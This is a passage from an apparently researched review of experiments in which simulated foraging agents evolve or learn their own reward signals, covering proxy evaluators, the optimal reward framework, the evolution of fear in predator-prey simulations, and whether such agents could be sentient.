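Several experiments on motivation report little besides performance, which is often easier to measure than drive. *The other half of the embodied mind*, a 2011 article on emotion in robots, describes work by Parisi and Petrosino on simulated two-wheeled robots that had to find food and escape from a predator. Some robots had an "emotional circuit", a group of extra units that received input when the predator was visible and influenced the robot's movements. The units could stay active after their input stopped, and a genetic algorithm set how much stimulation they needed and how long they stayed active.

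Robots with the circuit lived longer. They stopped looking for food and fled as soon as the predator appeared, while the others switched more slowly. The circuit gives the robot an internal state that persists after the predator is out of sight, which a simple reflex lacks. But in this version the circuit responds to something outside the robot, so the result is not evidence of an energy drive.

In related experiments, robots had to choose between eating and one other activity, which was drinking, mating, caring for offspring, or resting an injured body. They had hunger sensors and, where relevant, thirst or pain sensors. The emotional circuit again improved their performance. However, robots with and without the circuit had these sensors, so the comparison tests whether the extra units help, not whether the robots act on hunger. Some of the gain could come from the larger network.

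Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005), in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, compared agents that learned with agents that did not. Each agent had one or two internal levels that fell by 10% at every step, and its actions could raise a level by 0.1, lower it by 0.1 or leave it unchanged. The experimenters scored agents on how well they reached a level of 1.0 and stayed there. In two versions of the model, agents inherited a reward function and learned which actions to take over at least 10,000 cycles. In a third, they inherited the values of the actions directly and did not learn. When the experimenters reversed the effects of the actions every generation, only the agents that learned adapted.

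This is good evidence that learning helps when the world changes, but when an agent has only one level, it doesn't show whether the agent has a drive or a reflex. Suppose action A raises the level by 0.1. From 0.5, the level falls to 0.45 and then rises to 0.55. From 1.0, it falls to 0.9 and returns to 1.0. Action A is therefore the best choice at every level, and an agent that always chose it, without registering its level, would get a perfect score. An agent with two levels might have to trade one off against the other, but Damoulas and colleagues report its score, not which level it attended to when both were low.

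### A proposal to leave food unrewarded

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda published in September 2026, Belikov proposes a more direct measurement, asking whether agents would keep their energy stable if eating brought no reward. The agents would instead receive intrinsic rewards, which depend only on what an agent observes during its life. One such reward, based on a measure called empowerment, is higher when an agent's choice of action has more effect on what happens next. Its weakness is that an agent may find a toy it can control and play with it forever.

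Belikov's environment is meant to make that impossible to sustain. Every action uses energy, and low energy makes movements weaker and less predictable:

actual movement = energy × intended movement + noise

In Belikov's model, an agent's movements become weaker and noisier as its energy falls. If energy runs from 0 to 1, the agent's intended movement is multiplied by its energy, ignoring a minimum strength that Belikov allows, and the typical size of the noise is −ln(energy), up to a limit. An agent that intends a movement of 1 gets 0.9 with noise of about 0.11 when its energy is 0.9, and 0.5 with noise of about 0.69 when its energy is 0.5. An agent that gains reward from controlling its surroundings would therefore have an indirect reason to eat, although nobody has written down how much energy it should prefer.

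The planned measurements include average energy, time spent on toys, how quickly an agent recovers after hitting the minimum, and the energy level at which it starts moving steadily towards prey. The last measurement is close to a same-scene test. Researchers would need to compare the agent's intended movements as well as its actual ones, because a hungry agent would move differently even if its brain ignored energy.

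Belikov also proposes two ablations, or comparisons in which researchers remove one part of the design. The first would stop energy from affecting movement. The second would replace evasive prey with stationary food, because an agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to energy. Neither is a cut-signal test, which would have to freeze the energy reading while the agent's real energy kept falling. The first ablation removes the reason to keep energy high, but the brain still receives the energy reading.

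This proposal has no results yet. Its agents learn by reinforcement and do not evolve, and running out of energy makes them weak and erratic but doesn't kill them. If an agent's energy stayed stable, the agent would have acquired something like a drive without the modeller writing in a set point or making energy loss fatal.

### Which tests agents have passed

| Agents | What the designers supplied | Tests passed |
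|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin | The drive formula and set point, with no evolution | Same-scene, two-needs and learned-preference, because of the formula |
| Burtsev and colleagues | Two energy signals and the founders' instincts | Same-scene, and cut-signal by inference from the wiring |
| Acerbi and Parisi | Damage that heals with rest and, at first, the pain signal | Same-scene, for damage and not energy |
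| Seth's two-wheeled agents | A battery's influence on every link and a written score | Same-scene and two-needs |

Evolved agents can act on an internal state of need. The clearest case under selection by survival comes from Burtsev and colleagues, who built in the signal and let the agents evolve to use it. Only Seth's agents clearly weigh two independent needs by urgency, but they were selected by an explicit fitness score. None of these experiments applied the learned-preference test to evolved learners, though Ackley and Littman's agents would be good candidates.

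Polyworld would suit the cut-signal test because its agents' brains already receive their energy level as an input. An experimenter could take agents that slow down at food, freeze the input at "full" in half of them, and let their real energy fall as usual. If both halves grazed the same way, the grazing would not depend on the energy signal, even if it looked like hunger.

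## Whether the inherited sense of good and bad tracks survival

An agent can sense its own hunger accurately and still learn the wrong response to it. Its learning depends on its inherited evaluator, and selection corrects an evaluator only when its errors reduce the number of descendants the agent leaves. Ackley and Littman's experiment was an easy test of this, because their evaluators received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Batali and Grundy asked whether agents could evolve to judge their situation from inputs that didn't indicate their health or energy.

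### Sixteen states and four actions

Batali and Grundy built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Each state is a string of four bits, which could stand for anything, such as a nearby predator or an empty stomach. One rule determines which state follows each action, and another gives every state a fitness value of −1, 0 or +1. The agent receives the four bits but never the fitness value. No bit is reserved for the agent's body, because that would have been a strong clue about which bits mattered.

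In the count-flip world, each action flips one bit. A state with exactly two 1s is worth +1, a state with three or four is worth −1, and a state with one or none is worth 0. If an agent is in 0111, flipping any one of the three 1s leads to a state worth +1, such as 0011, while flipping the first bit leads to 1111, which is worth −1. An evaluator can't master this world by scoring each bit separately, because gaining a 1 is good for an agent that has one and bad for an agent that has two.

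In mod-inc, each action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number the bits represent. Fitness cycles through −1, 0 and +1 as the number rises, a pattern that is hard to recognise in binary. Small-world has a simpler fitness rule that depends only on the last two bits: 00 is worth +1, 01 is worth −1, and 10 and 11 are worth 0.

Three of the six agent designs could learn, and one of these closely resembles Ackley and Littman's pair of networks. In populations of 60, agents that reached better states left more offspring, so selection depended on an explicit fitness function rather than on survival. Batali and Grundy measured an evaluator's accuracy as the correlation between its outputs and the true fitness values. The table compares the design resembling Ackley and Littman's with a purely inherited action network after 200 generations, averaged over ten runs. The learners in this comparison made 500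 passes through the states. The correlations come from runs with 100 passes, and the extra passes did not raise them.

| World | Score without learning | Score with learning | Evaluator's correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.627 | About 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.499 | About 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.632 | Just over 0.7 |

The scores seem to be on a different scale from raw fitness, because an agent that made the best move from every state in count-flip would average a raw fitness of only 0.44. They are safest to compare within a row. Learning made a statistically significant difference only in small-world, where the evaluators were also most accurate.

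Batali and Grundy's explanation is that learning splits the problem in two. Evolution supplies a judgement of which states are good, and learning supplies the way to reach them. This helps when the two parts are easier to solve than the whole, as they are in small-world. In count-flip, the whole is already easy for an inherited network, which only has to add a 1 when there are few and remove a 1 when there are many. Agents there did at least as well on instinct as by learning, so there was little selection pressure to improve their evaluators. Batali and Grundy call their generalisations provisional because they are based on only three worlds.

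Batali and Grundy also tested agents that learned to predict the evaluator's output for each possible action. With 100 passes through the states, these agents' evaluators were barely better than random in count-flip and mod-inc. Batali and Grundy then stopped the agents from inheriting their starting behaviour, so that each one had to learn from scratch. The agents did much worse, but their evaluators became more accurate. This fits the shielding that Ackley and Littman described, in which good instincts protect a bad evaluator from selection.

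### Mistakes that help

Even the best evaluators in small-world made systematic errors. Batali and Grundy print one evaluator's outputs, which range from 0 to 1. It gave nearly 1 to all four states worth +1 and low values to all four states worth −1, but it also gave high values to three of the eight neutral states, 0010, 1010 and 1110.

One of these mistakes was useful to an agent in state 1100. Two of its actions lead to a state worth −1, and the other two lead to the neutral states 1110 and 1111. The learning rule treats any evaluator output above 0.5 as a success and anything lower as a failure. An evaluator that gave outputs above 0.5 only to states worth +1 would therefore have punished all four actions, leaving the agent no reason to prefer the harmless ones. This evaluator gave 1110 a value of 0.745, so the agent learned to go there and avoided the state worth −1.

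The same mistake led the agent to a worse choice at 0111. From there it could reach 1000, worth +1, or 1010, worth nothing. Its evaluator gave both the maximum rating, and the agent learned to go to 1010.

The threshold of 0.5 can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that learned to predict the evaluator's exact output evolved almost the same distortion. Both evaluators rate states ending in 0 as good and states ending in 1 as bad, with 0110 the only exception. Without that exception, the rule would have a correlation of 0.71 with the true fitness values, which is about where the average settled. The evaluators had apparently evolved to use a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies what matters and is easier to detect. Batali and Grundy suggest that an agent also benefits from being drawn to fewer states because it learns more about each of them.

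A third learning design predicted the next state for each action, then chose the action whose predicted result its evaluator rated highest. One agent with this design always predicted that the first bit would be 1, so it treated the 16 states as eight. This did no harm in small-world, where states that differ only in the first bit have the same fitness. Over the generations, the predictions of agents with this design became slightly less accurate while their fitness rose.

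Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted evaluator has advantages over an accurate one. Their examples show that particular errors helped, but the errors also did some harm, as in state 0111. They could have tested whether the distortions helped overall by comparing these agents with others given the exact fitness values as an evaluator, but they don't report doing so.

### The best reward for a particular learner

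The optimal reward framework gives a general reason why a good evaluator might differ from fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens to an agent over a lifetime of learning from r, F is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. F scores a whole life, while r guides learning from moment to moment, and the formula doesn't require them to be the same.

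An agent can sometimes achieve higher fitness if its inherited reward is for something other than what fitness measures, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an agent's fitness is the number of fruits it eats before it dies. A newborn wanders at random, finding a fruit about once in 50 steps and a tree about once in five, and it needs ten rewards to learn where to go. If fruit is rewarding, the agent takes 500 steps to learn and then eats a fruit every 10 steps. If trees are rewarding, it learns in 50 steps but then eats a fruit only every 20 steps, because it wastes time at bare trees. In a life of 600 steps, the agent rewarded for trees eats about 28 fruits and the agent rewarded for fruit eats 20. In a life of 2,000 steps, the totals are about 98 and 160. Rewarding fruit becomes the better option when the agent lives longer than 770 steps.

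Singh and colleagues use the framework to explain why animals find exploration rewarding. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do so. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. If exploration were rewarding only because the animal had learned to associate it with food, the effect should fade once the food stopped coming, but it doesn't. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Singh and colleagues infer that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it contributed to reproductive success. In their view, the rewards for exploring and eating differ only in how directly each behaviour contributes to reproduction.

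The framework uses a hand-written fitness function to identify the best reward from a list of candidates. It doesn't show that evolution would find that reward.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) starts from the same formula but adds a second standard, calling a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. The reward for trees in the example fails this standard, because an agent could maximise it by sitting under a bare tree. It is still the better reward for an agent with 600 steps to live, because the optimal reward depends on how much a real agent manages to learn in its lifetime, whereas alignment depends on what an agent would do if it fully maximised its reward.

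Abrantes and colleagues also explain why evolved rewards may never settle. When many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave. A reward that suited an agent's ancestors can become misaligned when its neighbours change, even if the food and terrain stay the same.

Their own solution is a handwritten reward that tracks the survival and reproduction of the agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives, which gives the agent some reason to help its family. They describe this reward as "given by God" and possible only in a simulation. A real animal can't observe how many copies of its genes exist, so its evaluator has to rely on things it can detect, such as sweetness or a full stomach.

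### Rewards that evolved through births and deaths

Singh and colleagues describe earlier work by Elfwing and others, who used a genetic algorithm to find extra rewards that helped agents learn. That research inspired Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, to let the whole reward function evolve, without a fitness score. Their agents move around a flat plane, gain one unit of energy from each piece of food, and lose energy by moving and simply by existing. An agent is more likely to die when its energy is low or it is old, and more likely to have a child when its energy is high. Its reward at each step is

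reward = food weight × food eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × strength of movement

A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes. It starts life with a random brain and has to learn all its behaviour from scratch, so inherited good behaviour can't keep it alive despite a poor inherited sense of good and bad, an effect known as shielding.

Both weights began near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. Almost every agent ended up with a positive food weight, and most had one above 4. The movement weight was strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three.

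Kanagawa and Doya had expected agents to evolve a dislike of movement, since moving uses energy. They suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns, which get no reward from food until they happen to find some. Like the reward for trees in the invented example, it gives them something to learn from. An experienced forager would do better without it, but the weights stay fixed for life.

How hard food was to find greatly affected how the weights evolved. When Kanagawa and Doya put the same supply of food into a smaller space, agents ate more than four times as much per step. The food weight then stayed only slightly positive, and the movement weight showed no clear trend. When food always appeared around the centre of the world, neither weight evolved much. An agent that can hardly avoid eating doesn't need a positive food weight, so selection has little effect on that weight. When the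 food patch moved from corner to corner, the food weight evolved much as it had in the original setup, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

In other versions, some food was low in energy or poisonous. The weights for these foods were less stable than the weight for normal food. Kanagawa and Doya call them less important, which again suggests that evaluators are most reliable about whatever affects survival most.

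### Fear, and attraction to predators

Fear is a harder case than hunger, because an agent that a predator eats learns nothing from it. An agent that waits for experience to teach it about predators may learn too late, so an inherited dislike of predators ought to be valuable. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested this by adding a second species that hunts the first. They also added two terms to the reward:

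0.1 × predator weight × closeness of the nearest predator + 0.1 × prey weight × closeness of the nearest prey

Closeness is 0 when nothing is in view and 1 at contact. As an invented example, suppose that a prey agent has a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20. A predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit per step, so ten steps at that distance cancel the reward from a meal. If the predator weight were +20, ten steps at that distance would be as rewarding as a meal.

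The table shows what the prey evolved. Kanagawa and Doya left out runs in which a population died out, and the second column shows how many runs they kept.

| Condition | Runs kept | Weights that evolved in prey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5 | Negative for predators in most prey in three runs, and positive in the other two |
| Predators with larger mouths | 5 of 6 | More strongly negative for predators and more positive for other prey |
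| Less food | 5 of 6 | Little change for predators, but more often negative for other prey |
| More food | 5 of 13 | Positive for predators in most prey |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 5 of 7 | Positive for pitfalls in all five runs |

Larger mouths make it easier for predators to catch prey, so the stronger fear in that condition is expected if evolved rewards track danger. The result for extra food is more surprising, because the food raised the average number of predators from about 23 to 25, yet fewer prey feared them. However, eight of the 13 runs in that condition are missing from the comparison, and the prey in those runs may have evolved differently.

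Prey's attraction to predators is the clearest case of an evaluator that seems to work against survival. In the two standard runs where most prey had this attraction, prey also evolved a strong attraction to one another. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual avoidance less necessary. They found some support for this in a third run, where the population split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage was mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups. The other, more fearful lineage was more often alone and turned more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps, but the two had coexisted for millions of steps before that.

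Grouping might explain why some prey could manage without fear, but not why they evolved an attraction to predators instead of indifference. The attraction seems to have affected the predators too. In the two runs where it was common, the predators' weight for seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because they had less need to look for prey that came to them.

In predators with large mouths, the inherited evaluator mostly gave eating a negative weight, although eating was their only source of energy. Such a predator may catch enough prey by bumping into them, whatever it has learned to want. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating prevents overhunting. In the run they left out, the predators had high weights for eating and for seeing prey, and they died out after the prey population collapsed. But restraint benefits every predator nearby, including greedy ones, so it isn't obvious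 how selection among individuals would favour it. Leaving out that run also made restraint look more typical than it was.

### Why agents came to like pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya put agents into a world with pitfalls and no predators to learn how much the evolution of fear depends on being hunted. The pitfalls do not move, and each collision drains 10 units of an agent's energy, as much as ten pieces of food provide. In all five surviving runs, the agents evolved a positive weight for seeing pitfalls.

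Kanagawa and Doya suspect the food is responsible. In a snapshot from one run, many pieces of food had collected around the pitfalls, presumably because agents ate the food in safer places first. Approaching a pitfall was therefore a good way to find food, though it was risky. Many agents in that run died near pitfalls, although some survived three or four collisions.

The agents had no good way to evolve a more accurate evaluator, because their reward function had terms for eating, moving, seeing pitfalls and seeing other agents, but none for damage or lost energy. An animal can like the place where it finds food and still dislike being hurt there. These agents could only like or dislike the sight of a pitfall, so a dislike strong enough to prevent collisions would also have kept them away from the food.

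Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting played an important role in the evolution of fear. Their comparison of predators with pitfalls can't establish this, because the two differ in several ways. Predators move, kill outright, and increase in number when hunting is good. The pitfalls also had food around them. Moving the food away from the pitfalls, or making the pitfalls deadly, would show whether agents can evolve to fear something that stays still.

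### Signals that change and signals that someone wrote

In all these experiments an agent keeps the same reward function for life, so only selection can correct it. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* instead describes a population whose reward functions changed while the agents were learning, without outside adjustment. In a simplified ecosystem, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, and it responded appropriately to new items in its surroundings. Reward functions that change this way can in principle correct an outdated proxy for survival before the agents that carry it die.

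Evolution might also make an explicit reward signal less important. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward is a starting point from which more specialised learning evolves. A reward signal carries limited information because it indicates how well an agent is doing but not why. A mutation might let other information, such as the colour of ripe fruit, affect learning. Selection keeps the mutation if it improves learning and removes it if it makes learning worse. As helpful mutations accumulate, the population relies less on explicit reward.

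If this happens, a network could learn from a cue that has reliably accompanied reward, without receiving the reward. Its learning would be only as good as the link between the cue and what the cue stands for. Researchers would also find it harder to check what the agent treats as good because, unlike in small-world, there would be no single output to compare with fitness.

Some papers with "evolutionary" in their titles use models that contain no evolved evaluator. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates a single agent that faces threats, prey and possible allies. Hu wrote the formulas for the agent's three rewards, which represent physical fitness, social value based on dominance, and social value based on helping others. Hu also chose a penalty of 20 points for death or social exile, and a multiplier that makes changes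 count 1.8 times as much when a resource is nearly gone. The agent has no genome or offspring, and the program resets it after a death and continues.

When threats were severe, learned helplessness rose from zero to about 15% in agents that learned from dominance, while agents that learned from helping others never showed it. The agents learn when to use such strategies, which Hu describes as emerging without being hardwired, but Hu provided helplessness as an option for cases where no other action looks worthwhile. The model may be useful for studying how a learner behaves under given rewards, but it isn't evidence about which rewards selection would produce.

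### When the signal follows survival

Evolved evaluators were most reliable when judging food, and mainly when food was hard to find. In the 2024 experiment, each agent had to learn to forage, and one whose evaluator didn't rate food as good was likely to die without reproducing. Making food easy to find removed most of this selection pressure. Inherited instincts can also remove it, as they did in Batali and Grundy's agents.

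Even the reward for food is a proxy. Kanagawa and Doya's reward formula does not include the agent's energy level, so a piece of food brings the same reward to a full agent as to a starving one. In Ackley and Littman's world, evolution could give weight to the energy level itself. The designers therefore partly determine what an evaluator tracks by choosing which quantities it can score. If they leave out the quantity that matters, selection can only put weight on something that tends to go with it.

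Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the form of the signal is also a problem. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so in their view a drive is closer to a minimum requirement than to a quantity an organism tries to maximise. Suppose a forager can accept at most a 1% risk of death per day. A dangerous patch provides 10 units of food a day at a 2% risk, and a safe patch provides 2 units at no risk. The best plan is to spend half its days at each, for an average of 6 units at a 1% risk. A reward that adds up food and subtracts a fixed penalty for risk can't favour this plan. If the penalty is below 4 units for each 1% of risk, the dangerous patch is always better, and if it is above 4, the safe patch is. At exactly 4, every plan is equally good.

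This is a reasonable objection to treating an individual's needs as one sum. It is weaker when applied to what selection favours in a simulated ecology, where no rule limits acceptable risk. A lineage that takes more risks can still spread if it leaves enough extra offspring, so selection does trade danger against food.

That trade-off depends on the world the agents' ancestors lived in. If food stopped collecting around the pitfalls, agents born with a liking for pitfalls would still learn to approach them. Many would probably die there before selection reversed the weight, even though they had all learned what their evaluators rewarded.

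## Whether an evolved signal of good and bad could be felt

If a designer gave the agents in the world with pitfalls a reward term for damage, and selection made that term strongly negative, the agents would have functional valence about injury and would probably learn to keep away from the edge. Whether they felt pain when they fell would still be an open question.

A fall could hurt only if the agent were conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes sentience, which is about feeling, from intelligence. An agent could therefore become an excellent forager without feeling anything.

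### The argument from shared origins

Selection produced feeling in animals. Simulated agents also evolved by selection, and they faced some of the same problems, such as finding food while avoiding predators. So selection may have produced feeling in them too, or might do so in a richer simulated world.

The philosopher Walter Veit's account of animals, as described in *How to Live in the Moment* (de Weerd and Dung, 2025), would support this argument. Animal bodies and behaviour became much more varied between about 540 and 520 million years ago. Animals had more actions to choose from, so they needed a common currency for comparing them. Veit thinks this currency was pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and that an animal does whatever feels best or least bad.

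Ackley and Littman's agents have a common currency, because their evaluation network reduces everything they sense to a single number. If needing a common currency were enough to produce feeling, these agents would be good candidates for it.

De Weerd and Dung object that hard trade-offs explain at most why valence evolved, not why it would be conscious. Veit accepts that a mechanism without consciousness could do the job, but he thinks felt valence does it more efficiently. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this. In Ackley and Littman's agents, for example, the evaluator is little more than a weighted sum, and it is hard to see what feeling would make more efficient. Nobody needs to assume feeling to explain what these agents do. This doesn't prove that they feel nothing, since a complete account of a mouse's neurons might not mention feeling either.

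The phrase "shared origins" also covers two different relationships. Mice and humans have a common ancestor, and the mouse's hunger circuits have close counterparts in the human brain. Simulated agents share only the process of selection with animals. Selection can produce the same trait twice, as it did with wings in birds and insects, which both need lift to fly. It is harder to tell whether selection would produce feeling in simulated agents, because nobody knows what function feeling serves. De Weerd and Dung mention Nicholas Humphrey's rival proposal that consciousness helps an animal understand its own mind and so predict what others will do. If he is right, an agent that only forages and flees would have no use for feeling, however good its evaluator was.

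De Weerd and Dung describe the sort of evidence that could help. If a brain mechanism for handling trade-offs were more active when people perceived something consciously than when they perceived it unconsciously, judging by their reports, that would connect the trade-offs to consciousness. A simulated forager can't report anything, so researchers have to find such connections in humans and then decide whether they extend to the simulation.

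### Testing a forager against a marker of sentience

One way to judge whether an evolved signal is felt is to look for a marker, an ability that is good evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs. Ordinary learning is not demanding enough to be that marker. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, points out that people can learn a surprising amount about things they don't consciously perceive. For example, experimenters have conditioned people to fear images shown too briefly for them to notice. So if an agent learns to avoid carnivores, that doesn't show that it feels fear.

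In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) propose a more demanding marker. They begin with eight features that, in their view, most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. These include an evaluative system, selective attention, integration of information over time, and a distinction between self and other. They then look for a single ability that requires all eight, and suggest unlimited associative learning, the ability to form so many kinds of association that an animal could never exhaust them in its lifetime.

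This kind of learning has five parts. The table compares them with the abilities of Polyworld's agents and of Ackley and Littman's agents as specified in the 2026 reimplementation. The verdicts are based on the published designs, not on experiments with the agents.

| Ability | Ackley and Littman's agents | Polyworld's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a pattern of features, such as a buzzing black-and-yellow object | Very limited, because each input has its own separate weight | Possible, because internal neurons can combine coloured pixels |
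| Learning about something with no inherited meaning | No, because all six kinds of object have inherited weights | Possible, but only for new arrangements of colour |
| Second-order conditioning, in which one learned cue gives value to another | No, because evaluations of objects never change during life | No built-in value to pass on |
| Trace conditioning, or learning across a gap in time | No, because learning compares only two successive steps | Possible, if activity in the brain outlasts the cue |
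| Quickly changing a value when circumstances change | Partial, because energy affects what a meal is worth | No built-in value to change |

Second-order conditioning shows most clearly what Ackley and Littman's agents lack. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the learning signal that many reinforcement-learning programs use:

learning signal = reward + discount × predicted value of next state − predicted value of present state

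Suppose a light comes before a bell, the bell comes before food worth 10, and the discount is 0.9. The program uses the signal to correct its predictions, so the bell's value rises to 10. The light's value then rises to 0.9 × 10, or 9, although no food arrives straight after the light. Without the reward, and with a discount of 1, the formula becomes Ackley and Littman's rule. However, their agents use the signal to change only their actions. If trees began to appear beside plants, an agent might learn to walk towards trees, but its evaluator would not rate trees more highly. That rating could change only through mutation in the agent's descendants.

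Yaeger is cautious about how much his agents learn, and writes on the Polyworld website that they can learn "in principle". Testing them for trace conditioning would be a reasonable place to start.

Birch and colleagues offer only a positive marker, so an agent that fails these tests could still feel something. Passing them would not settle whether an agent feels anything, because the marker is tied to living organisms. Birch and colleagues accept that people might build a machine that learns this way without the eight features. They would not count such a machine against their theory, because its abilities would derive from those of its conscious designers.

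This reply fits an evolved agent poorly, since nobody designed its brain. But Birch and colleagues also say that a computer virus has heredity only in a derived sense, because a person created the system it depends on. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that evolved in a world a programmer built. So their framework would not classify the agent as sentient even if it had all five abilities.

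Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka apply the idea to machines in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*. They wrote that no artificial agent yet had domain-general learning, and they described this as a major obstacle to building conscious robots. The simulated foragers are much further from such learning than the systems they had in mind, because a forager's world contains only a few kinds of object.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, give more weight to flexible values. They expect a conscious animal to treat the same thing as good in one situation and bad in another, and to set priorities among its needs. Seth's two-wheeled agent set priorities between food and water, but it learned nothing during its life, so it would fail their test. Jablonka and Ginsburg also argue that the choices of conscious animals led to elaborate signals between predators and prey, and between mates, that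 could not have evolved before consciousness. A simulated ecology could test part of this claim. If elaborate warning displays evolved there among prey whose predators had only simple learning, such displays would not be reliable evidence of consciousness.

### What researchers have measured inside evolved brains

Other researchers have measured the activity of evolved brains directly. In Polyworld, Yaeger and colleagues used a measure of complexity that is high when neurons influence one another but still behave differently:

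complexity = uncertainty about the whole network − the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each neuron once the others are known

A neuron that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of uncertainty. Two independent neurons of this kind have two bits together, and each still has one bit when the other's state is known, so their complexity is 2 − (1 + 1), or 0. If the two always match, they have one bit together and none once either state is known, so their complexity is 1 − 0, or 1. If a third neuron is added to two independent ones and fires only when exactly one of them does, the three have two bits together. The states of any two determine the third, so the complexity is 2 − 0, or 2.

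Yaeger and colleagues compared their ten normal runs with the ten lockstep copies, in which births and deaths were random. Complexity grew faster under natural selection for about the first 4,000 steps. By about step 7,000 the random runs had overtaken the normal ones, and from about step 8,000 they stayed significantly ahead, with an average complexity of around 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues think that selection favoured complexity until the agents could sustain themselves, then held it steady because most further changes did harm. In three of the ten normal runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, perhaps because a better way of behaving had evolved.

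If this measure tracked feeling, the agents in the random runs would end up feeling slightly more than those that had evolved to find food. That would be strange if feeling evolved because it helps animals survive. The problem is worse in the run bred directly for complexity, where spinning agents reached about 0.9. Yaeger and colleagues suspect that spinning maximised the variety in what the agents saw.

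Tomasik argues more generally that once a simple measure stands in for sentience, people can build trivial systems that score well on it. For example, scientists test for self-awareness by putting a dye spot on an animal's face and seeing whether it touches the spot when it looks in a mirror. A programmer could make a robot pass this test by giving it a spot detector and a rule to touch its face. Tomasik recommends using many tests at once and looking at the algorithms behind the results. Polyworld's spinning agents show that selection can also produce trivial behavior that scores well on a measure, even when no programmer intends to cheat.

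In *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, a doctoral thesis at Indiana University, Williams (2019) measured other properties of Polyworld's brains. As successful survival strategies evolved, the networks became more "small-world", meaning that neurons formed tight clusters but a signal could still cross the brain in a few steps. Their activity also moved closer to the border between order and chaos, and they processed information more effectively. These trends were statistically significant compared with populations that evolved without selection, and each was stronger in harder environments. Williams defines adaptive behaviour as action that supports survival, so his results concern what makes a brain useful, not whether the agent feels anything.

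Integrated information theory claims to measure consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), describes how much a network's pattern of causes and effects would change if someone cut the network at its weakest point. A network whose signals run only from input to output has a Φ of 0. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) linked integrated information to the success of small evolved agents. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested whether harder tasks favour a higher Φ.

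Albantakis and colleagues evolved agents that had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each agent had two sensors, up to four internal elements and two motors. A population of 100 evolved for 60,000 generations, and they scored each agent on the proportion of 128 blocks it handled correctly. They repeated this 50 times for each task and traced one line of descent in each run.

| Task | Block sizes to catch | Block sizes to avoid | Average final score | Lines with a perfect final score | Lines in which measures of integration rose significantly with fitness |
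|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | 33 |

Task 4 requires the most memory, because an agent must combine what it sensed over at least three steps. All eight lines that scored above 90% on it had evolved integrated brains, and the best of them had an average Φ of 1.13. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that environments that require more memory favour integration when a brain has few elements. They could not rule out that a brain with a Φ of 0 could solve Task 4.

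Task 1 shows the gap in the argument from shared origins. Of the thirteen lines that ended with a perfect score, seven had a Φ of 0 and six had a Φ above 0. If the theory is right, the six had some trace of experience and the seven had none, yet selection had rewarded them equally, and no one could have told them apart by watching only the blocks.

Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ for the circuits their program described. Because the theory concerns physical causes, one could argue that the relevant circuit is the computer's processor, whose wiring stays the same whatever evolves inside the program. In that case, the Φ values would indicate what an evolved brain might be like if somebody built it, not what the simulated agent experienced.

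None of these quantities measures valence. Suppose two agents have identical brains, except that one neuron fires near food in the first agent and is silent near food in the second, and every neuron that receives its signal has adjusted to the reversal. The two brains have the same complexity, because reversing on and off doesn't change how well the neurons predict one another. Φ would not change either. Even a very high value would not show whether an agent's experience was pleasant, unpleasant or neither. The block-catching agents also had no energy to lose and no injuries to avoid, so it isn't clear which of their states would have been bad.

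Batali and Grundy came closer to measuring valence when they correlated an evaluator's output with the true fitness of each state. This correlation tests whether a functional signal is accurate, but it would be the same whether or not anyone felt the signal.

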